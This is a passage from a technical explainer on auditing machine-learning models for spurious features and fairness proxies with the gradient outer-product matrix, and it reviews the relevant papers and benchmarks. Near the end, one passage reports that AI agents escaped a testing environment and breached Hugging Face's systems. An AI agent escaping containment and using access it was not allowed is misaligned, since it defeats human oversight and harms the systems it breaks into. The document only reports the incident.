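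sin θ ≤ 2‖M̂ − M‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁).

The denominator is the gap between the j-th eigenvalue and the nearest other eigenvalue. With a matrix error of 0.01 and a gap of 0.04, the sine is at most 0.5, so the angle is at most 30 degrees. With the same error and a gap of 0.01, the bound on the sine is 2, which does not restrict the angle because a sine never exceeds 1.

Such large errors can happen. Let M = diag(0.51, 0.50), and suppose sampling error lowers the first entry by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01. The estimate is then diag(0.50, 0.51). The estimated slopes along both columns are still nearly right, but the leading eigenvector points along x₂ instead of x₁, an error of 90 degrees.

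Each estimated eigenvalue is off by at most the matrix error, so with an error of 0.01, an observed gap of 0.06 guarantees a true gap of at least 0.04. If several eigenvalues lie close together, the auditor should report the subspace their eigenvectors span, because its accuracy depends only on the gap between the group and the remaining eigenvalues. Constantine and Gleich (2014), in *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo*, tested this on quadratic functions of ten inputs. When a large gap followed the third eigenvalue, they estimated the three-dimensional subspace more accurately than the one- or two-dimensional one.

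The bootstrap is a recommended way to check whether the estimated subspace is stable. The auditor draws gradients from the original sample with replacement, recomputes M̂ and its eigenvectors, and calculates the sine of the largest angle between the new subspace and the original one. After 100 to 10,000 repetitions, sines near 1 show that the subspace is unstable. The same repetitions give a range for each eigenvalue, and ranges that do not overlap suggest a real gap between the eigenvalues.

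*Discovering an active subspace in a single-diode solar cell model* warns that these ranges are biased and are not true confidence intervals, although the bias shrinks as the sample grows. The bootstrap also cannot reveal inputs that the original sample missed or correct inaccurate gradients. With a finite-difference step of 0.1, Constantine and Gleich saw a large gap in the estimated eigenvalues where the true ones had none. They developed the method for simulations that take a lot of compute, and they advise anyone who can compute gradients easily to draw more of them and use ordinary confidence intervals for the eigenvalues. Gradients are easy to compute in most audits of neural networks, so this advice applies there.

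### Why a protected attribute seldom has its own eigenvector

Let a again be −1 or 1 for sex, and let x₁ be an independent standard normal input. Consider

f = 0.98x₁ + 0.2a.

The gradient is (0.98, 0.2) at every input, so M has rows (0.9604, 0.196) and (0.196, 0.04). Its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue points along (0.98, 0.2), 78 degrees from the axis for a. The other eigenvector, (−0.2, 0.98), is within 12 degrees of that axis, but its eigenvalue is zero. An auditor who looked for the eigenvector most similar to sex would pick this one and wrongly conclude that the model ignores sex.

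The diagonal entry for a gives the correct answer, 0.04, or 4% of the trace. That share is small, but if the lender approves scores above 0, it approves 58% of one group and 42% of the other.

A column has its own eigenvector only if the product of the model's slopes along that column and each other column averages zero. This is uncommon, because models usually combine a protected attribute with other columns in the same score. Eigenvectors describe the combinations a model uses, so any named column can be spread over several of them.

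### Small eigenvalues that matter

Sometimes a protected attribute does have its own eigenvector, but with a small eigenvalue. Suppose a bank's fraud model gives a payment the score

f = 0.49x₁² + 0.2a,

where x₁ is the standardised difference between the payment and the customer's usual amount, and a is again sex. The slope along x₁ is 0.98x₁, which averages zero, so M = diag(0.96, 0.04). An analyst who keeps enough eigenvectors to cover 95% of the trace keeps x₁ and discards a. But if the bank flags scores above 1, it flags 20% of one group's payments and 12% of the other's. The rank of an eigenvalue has no bearing on whether that difference is lawful or fair.

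Constantine and Gleich advise against choosing how many directions to keep by their share of the trace. They recommend cutting at the largest gap between eigenvalues, as does *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015), because the retained subspace is then the easiest to estimate accurately. This rule is designed for accurate estimation, not for judging importance. In the fraud model it also discards a, because the gap between 0.96 and 0.04 is far larger than the gap between 0.04 and the zeros that follow.

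Small eigenvalues are also harder to estimate. Constantine and Gleich bound the number of gradients needed for a given percentage error, and the bound grows with the square of the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the one being estimated. It is 576 times as large for the eigenvalue 0.04 as for 0.96. The auditor should therefore test named attributes on the full matrix before discarding anything.

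Boonstra, Kim and Young (2025), in *Subspace Ordering for Maximum Response Preservation in Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, argue against ranking directions by eigenvalue. In their example, two classes have the same variances, 3, 2 and 1, along three columns. Principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance, puts the third column last. But the class means differ by 0, 2 and 5, so the third column separates the classes best. A classifier that uses only this column is wrong 0.45% of the time, compared with 50% for the first column and 26% for the second.

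This example is not quite a fair test of dimension reduction, since principal component analysis does not use the classes. Boonstra and colleagues also found improvements with methods that do, including sliced average variance estimation. Their approach ranks each direction by the difference between the class means divided by the spread within the classes. An auditor could substitute protected groups for the classes to rank the directions a model uses by how well they separate the groups. A direction along which the groups differ only in spread would still rank low.

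### How many directions to keep

An auditor who searches for unknown directions has to stop somewhere. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic and Uncertainty-Aware Dimensionality Reduction in Supervised Learning*, propose predictive order determination (POD), which keeps adding directions until they stop improving predictions. It works as follows:

1. Choose an upper limit on the number of directions, and split the data into folds.
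2. Leaving out one fold at a time, estimate the directions from the rest and train two prediction rules, one on the first d directions and one on all directions up to the limit.
3. Compare the two rules' losses on the fold left out, and combine the results over all folds.
4. Start with d = 0 and increase it by one until the difference in loss is no longer significant.

If d is already large enough, both rules have almost the same loss on every record, so the difference between their losses varies too little for a valid test. POD therefore evaluates the two rules on test sets that only partly overlap. In large samples, the probability of choosing too many directions is at most the significance level.

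In a simulation with 200 records and two relevant directions, POD detected in 96% of runs that one direction was not enough. An eigenvalue-based test that also kept false alarms low did so in 52%. On images of the handwritten digits 0, 6 and 9, each described by 16 numbers, POD consistently selected two directions, and a classifier using two directions had the lowest test error of those compared. A bootstrap-based method selected 3 directions when the upper limit was 8 and 14 when it was 16.

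The number of directions POD finds depends on the loss function. Suppose every applicant with x₁ above zero repays, and 60% of the others do. The best yes-or-no prediction is that everyone repays, so knowing x₁ doesn't improve it. In simulations with 2,000 such records and a 1% significance level, POD found no directions in 99% of runs when the loss counted wrong predictions, and one direction in 99% of runs when the loss scored predicted probabilities. An auditor who counted only wrong predictions would miss a column that raises the chance of repayment from 60% to 100%.

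POD also addresses what the data support, and it does not transfer directly to a fixed predictor. If the auditor replaces the outcome with the model's own output, a sufficient set of directions predicts that output perfectly. The best rule's loss is then zero for every record, so the variance the test relies on is also zero. The auditor can more directly predict the model's output from the first k directions on fresh inputs and report the share of variance left unexplained for each k. In the fraud model, x₁ alone leaves 7.7% unexplained.

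The choice is even harder when a neural network estimates the directions from data. *FlowSDR* (2026) cites only one theoretically grounded procedure for that case, which adds a penalty to the validation error. *FlowSDR* itself compares test errors without a penalty.

### Models with several outputs

A model may return several numbers, such as a probability of default and an interest rate, or one probability for each class. Each output k has its own OPG matrix Mₖ, and the auditor can add them with positive weights:

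M = Σₖ wₖMₖ.

Mean squared slopes are never negative, so they cannot cancel when summed across outputs. vᵀMv is therefore zero only if the mean squared slope along v is zero for every output. Adding the outputs before differentiating would not work, because class probabilities always add up to 1, so the slope of their sum is zero everywhere.

The weights matter because the outputs may have different units. Recording the interest rate in hundredths of a percentage point instead of percentage points multiplies its squared slopes by 10,000. A protected attribute that affects only the interest rate could therefore dominate M or nearly vanish from it, depending on the unit. Using a separate matrix for each output avoids this problem and shows which decision the attribute affects.

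Many classifiers compute a raw score for each class and convert the scores to probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. If three classes have raw scores x₁ + 5a, 5a and 5a, for example, the probabilities do not depend on a, but the squared slopes of the raw scores along a sum to 75. The auditor should therefore differentiate the probabilities or the differences between scores rather than the raw scores.

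### When the auditor tries many directions

A 95% interval for one direction is too narrow when the auditor examines many directions and reports the most striking. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. In the example with 2,000 inputs, the interval from 0.036 to 0.044 widens to 0.033 to 0.047 for 50 directions and 0.031 to 0.049 for 1,000. Each pairing of a direction with an output is one comparison, so 50 columns and ten outputs make 500. The widened intervals depend more heavily on the normal approximation, which is less reliable when a few inputs have very steep slopes.

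The correction takes much more computation with retrained models. To test each of 50 columns at an error rate of 0.05/50 by shuffling, the auditor needs at least 999 retrained models per column instead of 19.

Searching over all directions is equivalent to trying infinitely many. Let

f(x) = ‖x‖²/√200

with 50 independent standard normal inputs. The gradient is x/√50, so the mean squared slope is exactly 0.02 along every direction. In a sample of 2,000 inputs, however, the largest eigenvalue is typically about 0.027, because the leading eigenvector is the direction that happened to look steepest in that sample. An ordinary interval around 0.027 would treat this excess as real.

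Trivedi and colleagues' bound on the matrix error covers every direction at once, but for 2,000 inputs, 50 columns and a trace of 1, the bound is at least 0.5. Splitting the sample is more practical. The auditor finds a direction using half of the inputs, fixes it, and computes the mean squared slope along it on the other half, where the ordinary interval for a named direction is valid.

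## Has the method found spurious features in trained models?

Yes, it has found them in a handful of image classifiers. In most of these, researchers had planted the feature and knew what the OPG matrix M should show. In a lipstick classifier, M pointed to a part of the face where nobody had planted anything. A follow-up test supported this finding but lacked a control. Two benchmark papers report mixed results on how well M locates the inputs that matter. The main studies of unknown spurious features tested other methods.

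### Digits, stars and lipstick

Radhakrishnan and colleagues (preprint 2022, *Science* 2024) looked for spurious features on the diagonal of M. For an image, each diagonal entry is the mean squared slope along one colour channel of one pixel, so the entries form a picture that is bright where the model is sensitive. The diagonal is also much smaller than the full matrix, with 27,648 entries for a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels, compared with about 764 million in M.

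Their first experiment joined 50,000 small photographs of objects from CIFAR-10 to handwritten digits from MNIST, with a different digit for each kind of object. A network could learn the classes from either half, so only an audit of the trained model could reveal which half it used. After training, the diagonal was bright on the digits and dark on the photographs.

In the second experiment, the network had to tell trucks from planes in 1,000 photographs. Each truck picture had a small gold star in the upper left corner, and each plane picture had a black one. The star fit in a box of 56 pixels, 0.6% of the image, and the diagonal was bright only in that box.

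For these two experiments, Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't report the obvious check of swapping the digits or the stars to see whether the predictions change accordingly. They point out that M agrees with the first-layer weights, with a correlation of 0.85 in the digit experiment. But both matrices come from the same network, and M measures only the effect of tiny changes to the input.

A variant of the star experiment shows why an audit is needed even when test accuracy is high. The training set had 500 planes and only 53 trucks, again with a star that revealed the class. The network soon classified nearly all the training images correctly, but only about 80% of the test images. With further training, test accuracy rose to 99.38%, while the diagonal of M grew brighter at the star. The test images had stars too, so the apparent improvement came from the shortcut.

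The third experiment used ordinary photographs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network on 40,000 CelebA images to recognise whether a person was wearing lipstick, and it was right on 90.79% of test images. The diagonal was bright around the eyes. To check this, they replaced parts of every test face with the same parts from one person. Replacing the lips lowered accuracy by 3.66 percentage points, and replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 points, to about 64%. A kernel model trained on the same task lost 6.02 points and 39.06 points. (The paper's figure caption gives the network five hidden layers and its appendix gives it two, so anyone repeating the test should consult the published code.)

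### Are the two replacements comparable?

The two drops can't be compared directly because the pixels were chosen in different ways. Radhakrishnan and colleagues chose the eye pixels using the diagonal of M, so they replaced the pixels to which this model was most sensitive. They chose the lips because that is where lipstick goes. Replacing the pixels to which a model is most sensitive should cause a large drop whatever part of the face they cover.

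The size of the patches also matters. In a linear model with equal weights on independent pixels, replacing 400 pixels changes the output four times as much, in mean square, as replacing 100. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report no control in which a patch of the same size is replaced elsewhere, such as on the cheek or the hair. A better test would use hand-drawn regions of equal area for the eyes, lips, cheeks and forehead, and take the replacements from many people instead of one.

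The result for the lips is convincing even without a control. If half the test images show lipstick, a model that used only the lips would give every image the same answer after the replacement and be right half the time. This model was still right about 87% of the time, so it must have relied mostly on something else. The eyes are a good candidate, but the diagonal gives only a location. It doesn't show whether the model responds to eye make-up, which often goes with lipstick, or to signs of the person's sex.

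Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested whether the bright pixels are enough for the task. For six CelebA tasks, they kept only the 1.4% to 3.4% of pixels where a kernel model's diagonal was brightest and trained the model again. Accuracy rose every time, for example from 90.92% to 94.06% for recognising glasses. The selected pixels therefore carry enough information for the task, but the original model may still have used other pixels.

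### A benchmark with known signal pixels

To measure how often the diagonal of M points to the right place, Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, used synthetic images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class depends on a four-pixel shape, a T or an L, and the benchmark records which pixels belong to it. Katakam trained small networks on four versions of the task:

- In the linear task, the shape is brighter than the background.
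- In the multiplicative task, the shape multiplies the background's random values.
- In the moving task, the shape can appear anywhere, at any rotation.
- In the XOR task, the class depends on whether two binary values agree, and neither value alone carries any information about it.

The overlap score is the number of pixels in both the shape and the bright part of a method's map, divided by the number in either. Integrated gradients, one of the rival methods, starts from a black image and brightens it in steps to the real one, then multiplies the average gradient along the way by the pixel values. Katakam also proposes a hybrid that multiplies the gradient at each image by the square root of the diagonal of M, scaled so that its largest entry is 1.

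| Task | Diagonal of M | Gradient at each image | Hybrid | Integrated gradients | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.235 | 0.201 | 0.314 | 0.218 | 0.059 |
| Multiplicative | 0.337 | 0.090 | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| Moving | 0.080 | 0.225 | 0.233 | 0.540 | 0.061 |
| XOR | −0.062 | −0.038 | −0.080 | −0.142 | −0.008 |

The diagonal does best on the multiplicative task. The slope at a signal pixel is proportional to the random background there, so a single image gives a noisy map. Averaging the squared slopes over many images removes most of that noise.

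A score of 0.337 is also better than it looks, because the diagonal gives the same map for every image. If each image contains one of two four-pixel shapes that never overlap, a map that correctly marks all eight pixels shares only four with any one image, so its overlap is 0.5.

Using one map for all images also makes the diagonal fail when the shape moves. Suppose a four-pixel mark is equally likely to appear in any of 16 places that tile the image, and the squared slope is 1 on the mark and 0 elsewhere. Every pixel then has a mean squared slope of 1/16, so the map is uniform. An auditor would face this problem with a hospital label that technicians place anywhere on an X-ray, and would do better to inspect the gradient at each image, or to paste the label onto images and see whether the output changes.

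Katakam also tested a larger network, ResNet-18, on computer-generated scenes of metal and rubber objects. The network judged which material was more common with 91.5% accuracy. The diagonal's overlap with the objects was 0.149, compared with 0.130 for a random map, 0.109 for integrated gradients, and 0.179 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image. Katakam emphasises that the diagonal scored 37% higher than integrated gradients, but integrated gradients scored lower than the random map. The brightest pixel of the diagonal did not fall on an object in any of the 500 test images, whereas a random pixel did in 16% of them. These results are weak evidence that the method works on realistic images.

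On the small images, the diagonal kept improving until training ended at epoch 100, although accuracy had levelled off between epochs 70 and 85. Two saved versions of a model with the same accuracy can therefore have different OPG matrices, so the timing of an audit matters.

The benchmark measures whether a method finds the real signal, not whether it finds a spurious one. Katakam also made versions with a background pattern that differed between the classes, but the models trained on them learned little and were right only about half the time. No method did much better than chance at explaining these models.

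### Why XOR should not defeat the OPG matrix

Katakam attributes the failure on XOR to gradients that cancel on average, and concludes that the task requires second-order methods. The gradients do cancel when averaged, but M averages the squares and products of their components.

If the two binary values a and b are independent and each is −1 or 1, a model can compute the class as −ab. M is then the identity matrix, as it was for the earlier product x₁x₂, which shows that the model uses both values. The gradient at a single image is also nonzero. Katakam's explanation of the multiplicative task relies on the same property of squared slopes.

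It is therefore unclear why the diagonal scored so badly. The scores are also hard to interpret, because some in the XOR column are negative. A ratio of two pixel counts can't be negative, so that column must contain some other quantity. By another measure in the same table, the diagonal did best of all the methods, with its brightest pixel inside the shape in 50% of images, compared with 5% for a random map.

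The full matrix might reveal more than its diagonal. Suppose a model computes (uᵀx)(wᵀx), where u and w are the patterns of two shapes, and the two factors are uncorrelated with mean square 1. The gradient is (wᵀx)u + (uᵀx)w, so M = uuᵀ + wwᵀ. Its nonzero off-diagonal entries link the pixels within each shape. The diagonal would show the same bright pixels but not which ones belong to the same shape. Katakam lists using only the diagonal as a limitation.

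### A benchmark on tables

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026), a second benchmark, uses the full matrix to explain individual records. The method drops the eigenvectors of M with eigenvalues below 1% of the largest, then multiplies the gradient at a record by the resulting matrix. It multiplies each entry of the product by the distance between the record's value in that column and the column's average, and reports the results as shares.

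Katakam generated three synthetic datasets, each with 5,000 records, three classes and 20 columns, only five or six of which affected the class. One measure of an explanation's quality is the share of it assigned to the irrelevant columns. The comparison methods included SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs near each record.

| Synthetic task | Gradient filtered by M | SHAP | Integrated gradients | LIME |
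|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6.6% | 16.0% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nonlinear, few columns | 24.4% | 40.9% | 45.3% | 61.9% |
| Interactions between columns | 40.2% | 49.6% | 52.6% | 62.9% |

The filtered gradient also ranked the columns most accurately on all three tasks, though its lead was small on the first two. Its rank correlation with the true importances was 0.707 on the linear task, compared with 0.696 for LIME, and 0.534 on the interactions task, compared with 0.466 for SHAP. It was also hundreds of times faster than SHAP.

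The advantage disappeared on real data. Katakam used census records labelled by income and records of credit card defaults. For each method, Katakam replaced the highest-ranked columns with their averages, retrained the model and measured the drop in accuracy. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly, which gives a small area under the curve of accuracy against the share of columns replaced. All five methods had areas between 0.374 and 0.401, and on each dataset they differed by less than 0.01. The filtered gradient came last on the income data and third on the credit data.

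Katakam concludes that all the methods find comparably important columns. But the comparison doesn't include a random ranking as a baseline, so the near-tie could also mean that the test doesn't separate good rankings from bad ones.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. On the income data, removing the top 5% to 10% of columns slightly raised accuracy for four of the five methods, from 81.5% to about 82%. Katakam suggests that the retrained models switched to correlated columns. A model could therefore depend entirely on a protected column, and removing that column might still not lower accuracy, because the retrained model would use a proxy instead.

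### Ground truth about the data or about the model?

In the synthetic tests, Katakam calculated the correct explanation from the formula that generated the data. An auditor wants to know what the model computes, which may differ from that formula. If the model uses an irrelevant column, an accurate explanation of the model must include it, but the benchmark counts this as an error.

The networks probably did use irrelevant columns. They classified all the training records correctly, including those with randomly altered labels, but on the two nonlinear tasks they classified only about 85% of new records correctly. To fit the altered labels, a network has to learn accidental details, and the irrelevant columns contain many of them.

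Katakam leaves out records that the model classified wrongly, because the model may have used other columns there. But a model can also use the wrong columns and still classify a record correctly. The same objection applies to the image benchmark, where a map gets no credit for marking a background pixel that the model uses.

Scoring explanations against the data generator can favor a method that hides the reliance an auditor is looking for. In the earlier fraud model, f = 0.49x₁² + 0.2a, x₁ is how unusual a payment is, a is the customer's sex, and M = diag(0.96, 0.04). For a payment with x₁ = 1 and a = 1, multiplying each slope by its input gives 0.98 for x₁ and 0.2 for sex, which is 17% of the total. Multiplying the gradient by M first reduces sex's share to less than 1%. If sex is unrelated to fraud in the data, the benchmark would score the second explanation higher, even though the bank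 flags one group's payments more often.

A more reliable benchmark would use a model whose dependence on its inputs is known, either because someone wrote its formula by hand or because a direct test has confirmed it.

### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, confirmed the dependence with a direct test. They planted a signal (a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. They then added the signal to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as reliant on the signal if more than 85% of these images moved to the class where the signal had been planted, and as clean if fewer than 10% did so for every signal and class. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis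 in knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds.

They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation. They also tested concept activation, which measures the model's sensitivity to user-supplied concepts, and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction. They did not test the OPG matrix.

When the images contained the tag, a viewer who knew to look for it could see it highlighted in the gradient maps, but it was highlighted in clean models too. For bone age, the similarity between the gradient map and a map of the tag alone was 0.65 in reliant models and 0.56 in clean ones, on a scale where identical maps score 1. For dog breeds, it was 0.71 in reliant models and 0.76 in clean ones, so a highlighted tag was not evidence that a model relied on it. The methods performed even worse on the blur.

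Adebayo and colleagues imitated a user who doesn't know about the spurious signal by comparing maps from models that rely on it with maps from clean models, using images without the signal. They conclude that the maps would not alert anyone. The results for plain gradients don't clearly support this, because the similarities were between 0.32 and 0.42, and their rule of thumb calls values from 0.2 to 0.4 weak. The maps did differ, but a user with only one model has no clean model to compare it with.

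Their experiment with 200 people gives more direct evidence. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier. When the model relied on a spurious signal and participants had not been warned about such signals, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. With a warning, only concept activation lowered the median to 2. The explanations made people more doubtful, but participants who had not been warned did not clearly reject the faulty models.

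It is unclear how much of this applies to the OPG matrix. M averages over many images, which removes some of the noise in a single map. But if the audit images contain no tags, M describes the model's slopes only where the tag is absent. A model that responds to the tag as sharply as σ(20a) responds to a in the earlier example would have almost no slope there.

The blur causes a different problem because it changes each image differently. If B is the matrix that blurs the background, blurring changes an image x by (B − I)x. No single vector v represents this change for every image, so no value vᵀMv measures the model's response to it. An auditor who suspects blur can instead take the dot product of the model's gradient at each image x with (B − I)x, and average the squares. If the auditor doesn't suspect blur, the eigenvectors of M may give no recognisable clue.

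### A classifier in place of the viewer

People may miss information that the maps contain. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human viewer with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier was trained on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested on those of the other 30. Its accuracy is the score, and 50% means it found nothing useful.

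On pictures of coloured three-dimensional shapes, the classifier used integrated gradients to identify the models that relied on the signal, with 98.7% to 100% accuracy depending on which signal it was. It did so even with images that lacked the signal and belonged to unaffected classes, where a person would notice nothing in the maps. On simpler black-and-white shapes, accuracy was 72% to 83% overall and 59% to 69% for signal-free images from unaffected classes.

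Cardozo and colleagues also show that the similarity measures of Adebayo and colleagues can be misleading. They constructed an ideal explanation method, whose maps highlight exactly what each model uses, and a useless one that produces random maps. When they compared the maps of reliant and clean models on images without the signal, the similarity was 0.991 for the ideal method and 0.996 for the useless one. The classifier's accuracy was 82% for the ideal method and 51% for the useless one.

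But the result doesn't give an auditor a way to find an unknown feature. To train the classifier, Cardozo and colleagues needed 70 models they knew relied on the signal. The signal was unknown only in that the classifier had to find its traces without a description of it. An auditor who has one model and no particular feature in mind has no such examples. The study also tested integrated gradients, influential training examples and concept extraction, but it didn't establish whether OPG matrices carry the same traces. Each model has only one OPG matrix for a given audit distribution, so a direct comparison would be simple to run.

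### Using the model's errors

A model that relies on a spurious feature makes mistakes where the feature is misleading, and those mistakes can reveal it. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use this to rank candidate features in a fixed model, with ordinary class labels but no labels for the spurious feature. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect the images that the model assigns to a class, cut them into patches, and record the activations of a late hidden layer for each patch.
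2. Express these activations as sums of a few non-negative patterns, called concepts. People can interpret a concept by looking at the patches that activate it most.
3. For each misclassified image, change the activations by one step in the direction that reduces the error.
4. Score each concept by how often the step adds it to images that the model wrongly left out of the class, and removes it from images that the model wrongly included.

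Suppose the model misclassifies a waterbird photographed on land as a landbird. The picture already shows a waterbird's beak and feathers, so if the model relies on backgrounds, adding water to the picture is the easiest way to correct the prediction. Water therefore scores high as a candidate for the waterbird class.

Vitry and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, where 95% of the training birds appear against the matching background. The high-scoring concepts were mostly backgrounds, such as vegetation for landbirds and sea for waterbirds. When they suppressed these concepts in the hidden layer, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 45.9% to 63.8%. Suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%.

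On CelebA, with blond hair as the label and sex as the spurious feature, suppressing the concepts the method found raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random suppression gave 45.4%, but with a standard error of 17.9 points, so the effect of choosing the right concepts is less certain. The patches suggested hair shape and length, and the concepts corresponded only weakly to recorded sex, so an auditor who tested only for sex might have missed them.

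The method uses gradients of the loss, while M uses gradients of the output, but the two are closely related. For a model with two classes, let f be the logit, p the predicted probability and y the true label, 0 or 1. The gradient of the usual logistic loss is (p − y)∇f(x), and its outer product is

(p − y)² ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ.

Averaging this gives an OPG matrix in which confident mistakes have a weight close to 1 and confident correct answers a weight close to 0. An auditor with labels could easily compute it for the inputs or for a hidden layer. It would show what the model is sensitive to when it makes mistakes. It would not show whether correcting a mistake adds or removes a concept, because a gradient and its opposite have the same outer product. Vitry and colleagues did not test such a matrix.

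Their approach works only if the model makes enough mistakes to analyse. It may make few if the audit images have the same spurious correlation as the training images.

### A shortcut learned before the signal

A theory of how networks learn shortcuts suggests that a model can stop making such mistakes while still relying on the spurious feature. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study inputs with coordinates of −1 or 1 and the label y = −x₁x₂. A third coordinate, x₃, equals the label except in a small share λ of cases. The network has two layers of weights and trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using one small batch of examples at a time.

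They prove that the network learns x₃ first, and exponentially fast. It then classifies the majority of examples correctly and confidently, so those examples contribute almost nothing to further updates. Only the exceptions still push the network towards learning the product x₁x₂. If λ shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, there are too few exceptions for the network to learn the product from them. Accuracy then approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the product without the shortcut.

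The proof does not apply when λ is larger and does not shrink. In simulations of this case with 100 inputs, some of the network's units learned the product later in training, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. But other units continued to respond to x₃.

LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed the weights and did not compute an OPG matrix, but a simple function shows what one would contain. Let

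f(x) = −2x₁x₂ + x₃.

The first term of f is larger in magnitude than the second, so the sign of f matches the label on every input, including the exceptions. A method based on errors would therefore have nothing to analyse. The gradient in the first three coordinates is (−2x₂, −2x₁, 1). Its average, (0, 0, 1), shows only the shortcut, while M = diag(4, 4, 1) shows all three inputs.

In this model, x₃ changes the score but never the decision when the threshold for a positive answer is 0. If a later user raises the threshold to 2, the model will accept only the positive cases in which x₃ is also positive.

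## Can the method audit a system in use?

The mathematics allows the method to audit a system in use, but as of early December 2026 nobody appeared to have published an audit of a deployed system based on the OPG matrix, sliced inverse regression or active subspaces. In the experiments on lipstick, X-rays and insurance prices, the researchers trained all the models themselves. Companies may have run such audits privately.

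Some existing work uses similar methods. *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Network Using Active Subspace* (2019) computed active subspaces for an image classifier with uncertain inputs. Around most test images, the output varied along a single direction. Each direction applies to only one image, so together they don't describe the model over a population. *System And Method For Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, a patent application, covers a system that computes the covariance between a model's gradient and the gradient of an auxiliary model. The system produces one indicator for each protected attribute and checks whether their combined size exceeds a threshold. The patent claim describes the system's design but isn't evidence that it works.

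*Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (2025) considers two central subspaces, one for the outcome and one for the sensitive attribute, and builds predictors that leave out some or all of the directions they share. An auditor could make the same comparison with the model's output in place of the outcome, but looking only for shared directions would miss many cases where the output and the attribute are related. If a model uses x₁ + x₂ and the attribute depends on x₂ alone, the subspaces are two lines that meet only at zero, although the output carries information about the attribute.

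Published audits of real lenders look at outcomes instead. Goel (2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from a large American fintech platform, whose underwriting model leaves out race and gender to comply with fair lending law. Loans to men and to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other groups, which suggests these borrowers received relatively favourable prices. Goel traced the differences to errors in the model's risk estimates, which were too high for women.

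An OPG audit would not have found this. Suppose sex is unrelated to the other columns, half the applicants are women, and 10% of women and 14% of men default. The best model without sex then overestimates women's risk by 2 percentage points on average and underestimates men's by the same amount. Leaving sex out causes this error and also makes the model's slope along sex zero.

### Gradients, records and group labels

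An auditor who has the model file can compute thousands of gradients quickly, but one who can only send queries has to limit how many to estimate. Suppose a lender allows 4,000 queries and the model has 50 columns. Estimating a gradient by finite differences, with a step up and a step down in each column, takes 100 queries per applicant, so the auditor gets 40 gradients. A matrix built from 40 gradients has rank 40 at most, so at least ten directions will appear unused even if the model uses all 50. Testing one named direction takes two queries per applicant, so 4,000 queries cover 2,000 applicants.

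Companies may allow much less than that. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only external investigation was by three researchers, who worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

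The auditor also needs realistic inputs. *P2NIA* (2025) points out that the usual definitions of group fairness assume access to the input distribution, although outside auditors are unlikely to know what the training data looked like. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) assumes that the auditor has a pool of unlabelled records that include the protected attribute. Such a pool would also be enough for an OPG audit. But if the lender supplies the pool, the result depends on which records it chose to share.

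To check whether a direction is a proxy, the auditor also needs group labels, which American lenders often don't have. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, one of the four laws that *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) lists as the basis of fair lending regulation, makes mortgage lenders report applicants' race and sex. For most other consumer loans, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking for this information.

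An auditor may therefore have to guess people's groups, for example from names and addresses. Wrong guesses hide differences between the groups. The earlier lender approves 91% of one group and 9% of the other. If the groups are equally large and the auditor puts a random 20% of each into the wrong one, the measured rates are about 75% and 25%, and the gap shrinks from 82 points to 49. Real errors are not random, since people with unusual names or addresses for their group may also have unusual credit files, so the auditor can't just scale the gap back up.

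### What access, data and compute each contribute

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model, sending more queries or using a larger auditing program. For their fairness task, they trained 1,650 small classifiers with five inputs, including a binary sensitive attribute. Each classifier was trained on 5,000 records drawn from its own synthetic distribution. An extra term in the training loss pushed some classifiers to treat the two groups alike and others to treat them differently. The auditor had to estimate the fairness gap, which is the difference between the two groups' average predictions.

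The auditor in this experiment was a neural network, called a probe. It received a set of queries, half from each group, and the classifier's responses, and it estimated the gap. Goyal and colleagues trained it on 1,155 classifiers whose gaps they had measured, and tested it on 253 others.

| Resource | Range tested | Reduction in the average error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 0.04 to 0.10, with probes of 10,000 parameters or more |
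| Compute | Probes with 500 to 200,000 parameters | 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries |
| Access | The prediction alone, then the logit, then three hidden layers | 0.01 to 0.03 |

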